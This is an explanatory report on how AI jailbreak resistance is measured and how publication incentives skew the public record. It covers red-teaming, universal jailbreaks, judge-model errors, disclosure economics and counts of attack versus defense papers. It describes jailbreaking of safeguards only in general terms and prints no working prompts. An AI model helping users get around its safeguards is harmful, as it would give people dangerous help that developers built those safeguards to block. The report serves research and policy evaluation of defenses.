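# Publication incentives and the public record of AI jailbreak resistance

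## What is jailbreak resistance, and why is it hard to prove?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its developer built safeguards to block. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and users have looked for ways around the refusals since ChatGPT launched. Jailbreak resistance is the ability of a model and its safeguards to withstand these attempts.

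Governments have begun to act on claims about jailbreak resistance. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, after reports that researchers had jailbroken it. This was the first time the government had used export controls against an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Such disputes are hard to settle, partly because "robust" has several meanings and partly because no test can prove some of the claims people make.

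### The basic terms

To illustrate most of the terms, suppose a public library runs a chatbot that discusses novels but must never give away an ending.

The chatbot's safeguards are the training that makes it decline, the filters that check each question and answer, and the monitoring that lets a librarian notice a reader who keeps trying to get spoilers. Real systems have similar layers. Fable 5's filters, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), are smaller AI systems called classifiers, which block a reply when they detect a potentially harmful request or output. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably innocent so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. A library chatbot that refused to discuss novels at all would never reveal a spoiler, but it also couldn't help readers with ordinary questions about novels. A claim about resistance therefore means little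 without some account of how much ordinary use the safeguards block.

An odd wording that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending of one detective story is a jailbreak. If it works for nearly every novel on the shelves, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that can be reused across most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the leading companies' models, Xander Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, rather than a single bad answer. Definitions vary, however. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains, while Anthropic uses the term for a prompt that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviors. A company that reports no universal jailbreak may therefore be ruling out more or less, depending on the definition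 it uses.

Red-teaming is an authorized attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. For example, the library might pay three avid readers to spend a week trying to extract spoilers. If they ask for 100 endings and get seven, the attack success rate is 7%.

The readers could run a static test, trying the same fifty known tricks on every new version of the chatbot. In an adaptive test, they would change their approach based on what the chatbot blocks. Static tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but the developer may already have fixed everything on the list. 0DIN, a bug-bounty business that collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, ran its catalog against three successive Anthropic models in 2026. It found that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, where loss of access cut the testing short. The fall is good evidence that Anthropic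 is closing known holes, but much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to find a new one.

### Four things "robustness" can mean

Suppose the library now replaces its chatbot with a second version and tests both.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Endings that get through, out of 100 requested | 40 | 2 |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes | 40 hours |
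| What a successful jailbreak yields | Endings of unpublished manuscripts | Endings already printed in reference books |
| Does any jailbreak exist? | Yes | Yes |

The library can announce that its chatbot lets through one-twentieth as many spoilers as before, a newspaper can report that a tester broke it within a working week, and both reports can be true. A much smaller share of requests now gets through, jailbreaks take much more effort to find, and they enable much less harm. But at least one jailbreak still exists, and a yes-or-no test for whether any exist can't show partial improvement.

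Something similar happens with real models. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), government testers compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system, and more than seven hours to develop a new one for the other. The time required rose about fortyfold, but both systems could still be jailbroken. The institute also warned that a model's compliance may not be a good guide to risk, since the test did not establish whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

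The harm from a jailbreak can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks separately scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Harm can also increase, since a more capable model may let fewer requests through and still do more damage with each one.

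Developers have mostly stopped claiming that no jailbreak exists. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance, and that it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. Testers can check how narrow a jailbreak is and how much it costs to produce.

### Why failures never add up to a proof

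Testers can prove that a system is breakable by finding one working jailbreak, but they can't prove that it is unbreakable, however many attempts fail, because the next one might work.

Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of twenty tokens, and real prompts can be many thousands of tokens long. Most chatbots also generate their replies partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed if sent again.

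The general form of this argument predates chatbots. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley pointed out that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because security depends on what happens in an open-ended future. A password that nobody has guessed may be a good one, or attackers may not have got to it yet. Herley reported using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. No number of years without incident would refute a prediction that somebody will eventually guess it.

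Herley was mainly attacking claims that a defense is *necessary*, of the form "if you don't do X, you are not secure". To refute such a claim, someone would have to exhibit a secure system that lacks X, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. By contrast, a single successful attack refutes a claim that a defense is *sufficient*. As a result, Herley argued, new attacks keep adding measures to the list of defenses considered necessary, and no observation ever removes one.

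"This filter stops all jailbreaks" is a risky claim because one counterexample would refute it. "A chatbot without this filter is unsafe" is much harder to refute, so it deserves little credit unless its author says what observable difference the filter makes. Pessimistic claims can be hard to refute too. In June 2026, Anthropic thought it likely that testers would eventually find universal jailbreaks. CNAS holds that every model is vulnerable in principle, because a model learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from a limited set of examples and never learns it perfectly. Both views are plausible, but a prediction that somebody will "eventually" find a jailbreak can't be proved wrong unless it comes with a deadline and a budget.

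Herley makes that last point himself, and it limits how far the argument goes. A claim becomes testable once its author states a time interval, or the conditions under which a defense should make a visible difference. Researchers can measure how many guesses a password withstands, though this does not show whether anyone will try to guess it. Herley also noted that real attackers have limited knowledge and money, which makes estimates of probability useful in practice. The paper does not imply that failed attacks are worthless as evidence.

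Failed attempts can support a claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts of one kind and all of them fail. They can then be 95% confident that the success rate for that kind of attempt is below about 0.3%. That bound is useful, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were one in a thousand, all 1,000 attempts would still fail more than a third of the time, and an attacker who made 3,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to the kind of attempt the testers made.

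When a test stops before anyone has found a jailbreak, statisticians call the result censored: it gives a lower limit on the effort needed to break the system, but no upper limit. CNAS describes a January 2026 case in which red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on an Anthropic defense without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find narrower ones. With the methods they had, finding a universal jailbreak would have taken those red-teamers more than 1,700 hours. The following month, the UK AI Security Institute developed what CNAS calls the strongest jailbreaking method up to then. A lower limit applies to the attackers who were tested, and a better method can make it obsolete.

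### What counts as a success?

The asymmetry depends on everyone being able to recognize a successful attack. With language models, unlike in earlier research, that is often not the case.

Before chatbots, most work on attacking AI models concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. An attacker would alter a photograph of a cat very slightly so that the classifier labeled it as something else. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why these attacks were easy to score. Researchers agreed on a limit for the alteration, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Software could search for the most damaging alteration within the limit better than people could, by calculating which pixel changes would increase the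 classifier's error. Even so, a decade of work left this "toy" problem largely unsolved, and many published defenses had weak evaluations.

Language models have none of those conveniences. A prompt can be any text of any length, so there is no natural limit on what counts as a fair attack. Automated search works poorly on words, and when Rando and colleagues wrote, human attackers still found the worst cases more reliably than software did. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. For example, if a user types in a dangerous passage and the model repeats it on request, the output is harmful even though it tells the user nothing new.

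Some researchers think the problem is simpler for chatbots than for image classifiers, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier has to label cats "cat" and guacamole "guacamole", whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that checking for the absence of knowledge is no easier, because the same knowledge can take so many forms. This seems right about measurement, but it does not show that a resistant chatbot is harder to build than a resistant classifier.

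Researchers usually have another AI model, the judge, score the answers. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack that confuses the target model may also confuse the judge. And a defense that contains a filter much like the judge will get an excellent score regardless of how well it works, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

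Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what an imperfect judge does to the numbers. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that researchers should expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Under the formula, most of the jailbreaks reported for a well-defended model can be false alarms. If the true rate is 1% and the judge recognizes 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate is almost 6%. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language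 Models* (2026), a red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 covering 7,826 harmful requests, put every apparent success through a second, independent round of judging. This filters out false alarms but cannot recover successes that the first judge missed.

The requests used to test jailbreaks may be badly chosen. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of ten "harmful" requests in this category. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

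A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the first figure was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so the gap between them cannot show which method is better.

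A single jailbreak can still be informative. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that seeks an "existence proof", an example of the system doing something it should not, from red-teaming that seeks a measurement, and they mainly criticize the latter. But even an existence proof requires agreement that the example is a real jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

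### Who reports the results

Five groups produce nearly all of the public evidence, and each has its own reasons to publish or not to publish. Academic researchers write papers that propose attacks and defenses or test other people's. Independent jailbreakers, like the hacker in the Fable 5 dispute, break models on their own initiative and often announce it on social media. AI companies test their own models and describe the results in blog posts and system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Security vendors, which sell testing or protection, publish findings about other companies' models. Cisco, for instance, reported success rates of up to 88% for requests about biological weapons, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). Government and non-profit organizations outside the companies also test models. The UK AI Security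 Institute does this both before and after release, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

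## Why do researchers, companies and sellers publish some results and withhold others?

All five groups decide which of their results to release. If that decision depends on how a test turned out, which statisticians call selection, the published results are an unrepresentative sample of the tests, even if each one is accurate.

### The file drawer

A well-known example of selective publication comes from psychology, where researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one as strong no more than 5% of the time. If 100 laboratories test a treatment that does nothing, about five will get a significant result by luck. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme view in which journals publish the 5% of studies that were significant by luck, while the other 95% stay in file drawers. A reader of those journals would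 see about five studies supporting the treatment and none of the studies that found no significant effect.

Researchers have since found milder versions of this in medicine. *Common Misteaks*, a University of Texas guide to statistical errors, quotes a 2009 review that concluded that a clinical trial is more likely to be published, and tends to appear sooner, if its findings are positive. Another paper it cites traced much of the bias to researchers who never presented their results at a conference or submitted them to a journal.

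If 100 students each try a new attack on the same chatbot and only the five who succeed write papers, readers learn correctly that the chatbot can be jailbroken. But they don't know the denominator, which is the total number of attempts, so they can't tell whether a new idea for an attack nearly always works or works one time in twenty.

### Why silence can backfire

Selective publication misleads readers who take published results at face value. Suspicious readers might treat silence as bad news, which changes which results are worth publishing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both conclude that such suspicion leads a seller who can prove a product's quality to disclose it, even if the quality is poor.

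Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer assumes that the box is empty.

The same thing can happen across a whole market. Suppose 100 firms sell chatbots, and the scores for the quality of their safeguards are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own score and can prove it for free. Buyers pay one dollar per point. If a firm doesn't disclose its score, they pay it based on the average score of all the firms that don't disclose theirs.

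If every firm is silent, the silent firms' average score is 50. Firms above 50 can earn more by disclosing their scores, so they do. The remaining silent firms score from 0 to 50 and average 25, so every firm above 25 now discloses too. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a firm with a score of zero has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling. Let T be the score below which firms stay silent, so that the silent firms average T/2. A firm scoring exactly T must earn the same whether it discloses or not, so T = T/2, which is true only if T is zero.

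This would help anyone trying to judge jailbreak resistance, but it depends on demanding assumptions. One is that outsiders can check the claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. Similarly, "Ten testers spent 100 hours and found no universal jailbreak" is easier to check than "Our most robust model yet."

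Milgrom points out a stronger assumption, that buyers can verify both each result and the statement "I have reported everything I know". An AI company can invite outsiders to repeat a test, but it would find it much harder to prove that it ran no others. In a variation on Milgrom's model, the seller has N results but the buyer can absorb only k of them, so the seller reports the k best. If a firm runs ten independent tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, its best score will average about 91. Buyers can allow for this only if they know how many tests the firm ran. Milgrom left the case where they don't know for others to study.

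### Two things that stop the unraveling

A company may withhold a result because disclosing it would mean paying to verify the claim or giving competitors information that would hurt the company. Kevin Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, set out the standard version of this argument, which goes back to papers by Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983. An AI company, for example, might have to pay for outside testing and reveal how its filters work.

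Suppose disclosure costs each firm 20. A firm at the threshold gets T − 20 if it discloses and T/2 if it stays silent. Setting these equal gives

T − 20 = T/2, so T = 40.

Firms that score below 40 stay silent, and buyers correctly value them at their average of 20. A firm that scores 30 would net only 10 after paying the disclosure cost of 20, so it does better by staying silent. If disclosure cost 50 or more, no firm would disclose.

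In this model, disclosure also wastes money for the firms as a group. Buyers pay 50 on average whether or not anyone discloses. But 60 of the 100 firms spend 20 each to stand out, which leaves the average firm with 38. As Smith notes, a firm would rather commit in advance never to disclose. This gives an industry a reason to resist disclosure rules even if its best firms would volunteer their results.

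Some firms may also have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. In the model that grew out of this work, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can pretend to have none either.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but only half of the 100 firms have verifiable evidence about their safeguards. The 50 firms without evidence are silent and average 50. Among the 50 firms with evidence, those scoring below T are silent too. There are T/2 of them, and they average T/2. A firm at the threshold is indifferent when T equals the average of all the silent firms:

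T = (50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) / (50 + T/2).

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41. Roughly 21 firms withhold bad results, and buyers can't tell them apart from the 50 firms that have no results. Buyers therefore overpay the firms that withhold results and underpay those that never ran a good test.

Both frictions can apply at once. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines them, and with the numbers used here the threshold rises to about 63.

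| | Informed firms that stay silent | Buyers' value for a silent firm | Share of all firms that disclose | Average score of firms that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free disclosure, all firms have evidence | None | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Disclosure costs 20 | Below 40 | 20 | 60% | 70 |
| Half of firms lack evidence | Below 41 | 41 | 29% | 71 |
| Both | Below 63 | 43 | 19% | 81 |

The true average is 50 in every row, so a reader who averaged the published scores in the last row would be far too optimistic. How to interpret a firm's silence also depends on its cause. If disclosure is costly, every silent firm is below 40. If many firms lack evidence, most silent firms are average, so silence is only weak evidence of a problem. Hiding bad results gets harder as testing becomes routine. If only a tenth of firms lacked evidence and disclosure were free, the score below which firms withhold results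 would fall from 41 to 24.

These models are only a rough guide. Bertomeu and colleagues show that costs don't always prevent full disclosure. If very bad outcomes are common enough, buyers think so poorly of silent firms that even an expensive disclosure is worthwhile. All the models also assume that buyers know how quality is distributed, which nobody knows for jailbreak resistance.

### When buyers can't check at all

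Unraveling happens only if buyers can verify sellers' claims. When they can't, the natural model is the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Anderson imagines a town with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers first offer the average value, $2,000, but the owners of good cars won't sell at that price. That leaves only lemons on sale, and the price drops to $1,000.

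Anderson thought this helped explain why bad security products drive out good ones. His later work with Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), gives the example of antivirus software. Customers who can't tell good from bad might as well buy a $10 product as a better one for $20.

A business choosing a chatbot has the same problem, because it can judge how well the chatbot writes but not how long an expert would need to jailbreak it. Anderson adds that the problem gets worse when the people who evaluate a product don't suffer if it fails. This applies strongly to jailbreaks that help someone attack a third party, since the seller and buyer avoid much of the harm. The lemons model therefore implies that AI companies will spend too little on safeguards that customers can't see, and that customers will give too little credit to the companies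 that do spend.

Independent evaluation is the obvious remedy, but its reliability depends partly on who pays for it. Under an American scheme known as the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it intended to use. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the seller pays, which gives it a reason to look for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions. Anderson reported that the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. Because disputed cases are a selected sample, this is good evidence that the incentive can do damage but poor evidence of how often it does.

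Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes that security is a market for lemons. It argues that Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas security companies are as ignorant as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, despite large differences in the number and cost of incidents. The survey shows how little the users of security products know, but not whether the sellers know more. AI companies seem to fall between these two cases, since they have internal test results that their customers never see but don't know how their safeguards will fare against future attacks.

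### Reasons to publish bad news

In practice, firms volunteer a good deal of bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial share of negative surprises among the earnings forecasts that managers choose to publish, which the simple models rule out. They explain this by proposing that the cost of disclosure varies between firms in ways outsiders can't observe. Smith mentions that managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, and may fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news.

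An AI company can gain from a reputation for candor in the same way, because readers have more reason to believe its good results if it also publishes bad ones. Many people who work on AI safety also think they should publish evidence of danger whether or not it helps their employer. And a company may benefit from warning others if the warning helps prevent an accident with another company's model that would hurt the whole industry.

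Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this last motive together with a drawback specific to technology races. A warning that a model can do something dangerous also suggests that its developer has built a powerful model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access while others fixed them. OpenAI's chief executive later described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". A competitor might well have concluded that it needed to hurry, although Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

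Some made-up numbers show how Ding's model works. Suppose two-thirds of the labs that discover a danger are at an advanced stage. A warning is worth 10 to any lab, before the cost of preparing it, and a competitor responds to half of all warnings by speeding up. When that happens, an advanced lab loses 12, because it has a lead to protect, and any other lab loses 4. An advanced lab will therefore publish only if the warning costs less than 10 − 12/2 = 4 to prepare, and any other lab only if it costs less than 10 − 4/2 = 8. If preparation costs are spread evenly, the advanced labs publish half as often as the others, so they make up only half of the labs that issue warnings.

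Ding's model concerns warnings about dangerous abilities, but a company that publishes a serious jailbreak of its own AI model reveals something similar, because it has to admit what the AI can do once its safeguards fail. If Ding is right, the companies with the most capable models will stay silent most often, even though their information matters most. This result is so far theoretical, with no data behind it. Ding also finds that paying labs to publish can backfire by making competitors speed up more often. In Ding's model, a confidential channel alongside public warnings reduces this response, but it does not make the public record more complete.

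### Legitimate reasons to withhold

A working jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone build one, and publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it gives attackers time to exploit it. These are good reasons to withhold a method, but weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a test succeeded, how long it took and how many attempts failed. Even knowing that a test succeeded may encourage attackers to start looking for a jailbreak, but testers can usually publish the result without the method, or publish both once there is a fix. Safety concerns should therefore lead to vague or delayed reports more often than permanent silence.

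The protection gained by keeping a flaw secret depends on whether attackers would find it themselves. Anderson thought they usually wouldn't. His example is a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 10%, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) If two searches rarely find the same flaw, few attackers will discover one that is kept secret.

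*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper on how to release AI models responsibly, argues that as AI pushes the cost of searching for flaws toward zero, attackers find them with or without disclosure. That would weaken the case for long embargoes. It is less clear that this applies to jailbreaks, because the developer can often add a filter within days, so even a short delay may be enough.

### What each group can be expected to publish

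The table below applies these ideas to the five groups. "Attack" means an attempt to jailbreak a model, and "defense" means a safeguard that the group built, sells or recommended. Each cell lists what the group gains and risks by publishing, and whether the predicted effect on the public record is to make models and their safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. The predictions assume that the record contains too many of the results a group readily publishes and too few of those it withholds. Withholding failed attacks, for example, makes models look weaker.

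| | Successful attack | Failed attack | Working defense | Failed defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Gain: a clear, novel paper. Risk: helping attackers. **Weaker** | Gain: little. Risk: rejection by journals. **Weaker** | Gain: a paper, perhaps adoption. Risk: somebody breaks it. **Stronger** | Gain: little. Risk: wasted effort. **Stronger** |
| Independent jailbreakers | Gain: fame, job offers. Risk: account bans, legal trouble. **Weaker** | Gain: almost nothing. Risk: looking unskilled. **Weaker** | Few build defenses. **No prediction** | Few build defenses. **No prediction** |
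| AI companies, on their own models | Gain: a name for candor. Risk: lost sales, regulation, copycats. **Stronger** | Gain: support for safety claims. Risk: a quick refutation. **Stronger** | Gain: customers' trust. Risk: teaching rivals and attackers. **Unclear** | Gain: others avoid the mistake. Risk: exposing a weakness. **Stronger** |
| Security vendors | Gain: publicity, demand for products. Risk: a dispute with the developer. **Weaker** | Gain: some credibility. Risk: a weaker sales pitch. **Weaker** | Gain: sales. Risk: somebody breaks it. **Stronger** | Gain: little. Risk: lost customers. **Stronger** |
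| Government and non-profit testers | Gain: proof that testing is useful. Risk: public danger, lost access to models. **Slightly stronger** | Gain: better-informed policy. Risk: seeming to endorse a product. **Slightly weaker** | Gain: proof that their advice helps. Risk: seeming to endorse it. **Slightly stronger** | Gain: better advice next time. Risk: embarrassment. **Slightly stronger** |

Incentives can easily be used to explain either choice after the fact. We can say that a company published a failure to gain a reputation for candor, or that it withheld the failure to protect its sales. Herley's objection to unfalsifiable security claims applies here, so each prediction must be one that evidence could contradict.

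For academics, the predictions about attacks rest largely on what a paper has to show to count as finished. Zhang (2026) writes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that claims about attacks "need only be existential", while claims about defenses are "implicitly universal". An attack paper only has to beat one model in a setting that suits the attacker, whereas a defense has to work against many attackers and on many models without making the system less useful. An author who proposes a defense therefore has an incentive to stop testing while it still works. The predictions for the two "success" cells would be in doubt if independent teams repeated published attacks and defenses and mostly got the original results. The predictions about failures would be wrong if complete laboratory logs showed that failed attacks and failed defenses are published about as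 often as successful ones. A surplus of attack papers would be much weaker evidence about these incentives because, as Zhang concedes, a field that doesn't yet understand its threats may need more attack research than defense research.

Independent jailbreakers have the simplest incentives, and they are likely to publish their successes but not their failures. This prediction would be wrong if they regularly reported the models they couldn't break and the hours they spent trying. One important exception is when a jailbreaker sells a finding to a bug bounty program, often under a non-disclosure agreement, which keeps a success out of the public record and makes the model look stronger.

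An AI company would refute the prediction about successful attacks if it regularly reported breaches of its own safeguards before outsiders found them, at rates that outsiders later confirmed. It would largely refute the other two predictions if it also published the tests in which a new model did worse than the old one, and described safeguards it had tried and dropped. It is harder to predict what a company will publish about defenses that work. Zhang argues that companies have little reason to describe their protections in detail, so the academic literature can seem to lack defenses that are in daily use. But a company also has good reason to announce that its defenses work, so it will probably publish an impressive headline figure without the details needed to check it. Papers that let outsiders repeat the tests on deployed safeguards would be evidence against that guess.

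Given their incentives, security vendors can be expected to publish results that make other companies' models look weak and their own products look strong. The first prediction would be wrong if vendors published just as readily about models that resisted their attacks. The second would be wrong if independent tests of their products matched the advertised results and found no unreported failures.

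The predictions for government and non-profit testers are modest because these testers don't sell models or protection. If an institute released its full test records and they showed a large skew in either direction, that would refute all four predictions. Governments do have one strong motive for secrecy. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff discover a new way to break into Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and the agency would get credit for them. A public testing institute has a different job, but an intelligence agency that found a universal jailbreak might reason the same way, in which case the discovery would never enter the public record.

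## Does the research literature contain more attacks than defenses?

Researchers who have counted AI security papers generally find more attacks than defenses, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers they count. In the main count, published in May 2026, Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 to 1. The count covers all of AI security, including attacks on image classifiers and on the privacy of training data, so only part of it concerns jailbreaks.

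### How Zhang counted

Zhang started with 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers from leading security conferences such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Such papers review and organize the research on a fairly mature topic. Zhang then sorted the works cited in the 16 papers by hand, using each work's title and the review's description of it, and checked the abstract if those left any doubt.

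Zhang classified a work as an attack if its main contribution was to find, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness, and as a defense if it was to prevent, detect or limit such attacks, or to certify that a model withstands them. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks and papers with no clear main contribution, and counted each work once, even if several reviews cited it.

Zhang also recorded how many attack and defense papers a second group of surveys cited. For the 15 surveys with a usable ratio, the average was 2.15 attack papers per defense paper. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the gap. If one survey cites four attacks for every defense and another cites four defenses for every attack, the two balance out, but their ratios of 4 and 0.25 average 2.1. Zhang's table gives no ratio for a sixteenth survey, which cited 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers. Together, the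 16 surveys cited 641 attack papers and 442 defense papers, or 1.45 to 1, although this counts a paper twice if two surveys cite it.

### Two reviews that move the result

Zhang lists the totals for each of the 16 systematization papers, so readers can easily check how much the result depends on any one paper. The totals in the table below are higher than 644 and 518 because they include repeated citations.

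| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| All 16, with the labels for facial recognition swapped | 752 | 598 | 1.26 |

The first of these two reviews, by Suya and colleagues, is about how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, in which the attacker can see a model's answers but not its inner workings. It cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers. The second, by Li and colleagues, covers defenses with a mathematical proof that sufficiently small changes to an input won't change the model's answer. It cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Both reviews cite what their topics require, so the overall ratio partly reflects which topics people chose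 to review.

The label in the last row of the table is debatable. Zhang counts tools that help people evade facial recognition as attacks, because they defeat an AI system. Someone who uses one to avoid surveillance would probably call it a defense.

Attacks outnumber defenses in 12 of the 16 reviews according to Zhang's table (11 according to the text), and the median review cites about 1.8 attack papers per defense paper. It seems safe to say that these reviews cite more attacks than defenses, but not to rely much on 1.24 or any other exact figure.

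### Jailbreak papers

Four of the surveys in Zhang's second group deal with language models and give counts for both attacks and defenses. Together they cite 156 attack papers and 86 defense papers, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Much of the gap comes from *Jailbreaking LLMs*, a 2026 survey by Hakim and colleagues, which cites 41 attacks and eight defenses. Without it, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1. One of the other three, by Knowlton and colleagues, cites slightly more defenses than attacks.

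Wang and colleagues' systematization paper on jailbreak guardrails, the filters and similar protections that developers put around a model, cites 35 attack papers and 58 defense papers. A review of guardrails would be expected to cite more defenses, but the topic doesn't always decide the balance. *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a survey by Dong and colleagues, cites 37 attacks and 17 defenses. Adding the guardrail review to the four surveys gives 191 attacks and 144 defenses, or 1.3 to 1. Jailbreak research probably contains more attack papers than defense papers, but five overlapping bibliographies can't establish by how much.

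### Security conferences and AI conferences

The balance varies much more between conferences. In Zhang's main count, security venues account for 189 attacks and 90 defenses (2.10 to 1), while AI venues account for 332 attacks and 297 defenses (1.12 to 1). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 123 attacks and 131 defenses among preprints and papers published elsewhere.

The ratio of attack papers to defense papers is 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security and 3 to 1 at the IEEE symposium. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, have more defenses than attacks, with ratios of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.95. Computer vision conferences are an exception among the AI venues, with ratios from 4.6 to 1 at CVPR to 17 to 1 at ECCV, though the ECCV figure may be based on very few defense papers. Zhang suggests that vision researchers have long used attacks to expose the weaknesses of image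 classifiers, while defenses struggled to earn lasting credibility.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, counted conference papers instead of relying on citations. At USENIX Security and the IEEE symposium in 2023, they found 21 attack papers and four defense papers on evasion, which means altering an input so that a model makes a mistake. This covers only two conferences in one year, but it supports Zhang's finding that security conferences lean strongly toward attacks.

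Someone who reads only papers from security conferences will therefore get a gloomier picture of jailbreak resistance than someone who reads NeurIPS papers. This could be because security reviewers prefer attacks, or because researchers send attacks to security conferences and defenses to AI conferences. We can't tell which from accepted papers alone, because we would also need to know what the conferences rejected.

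### Papers that nobody can count

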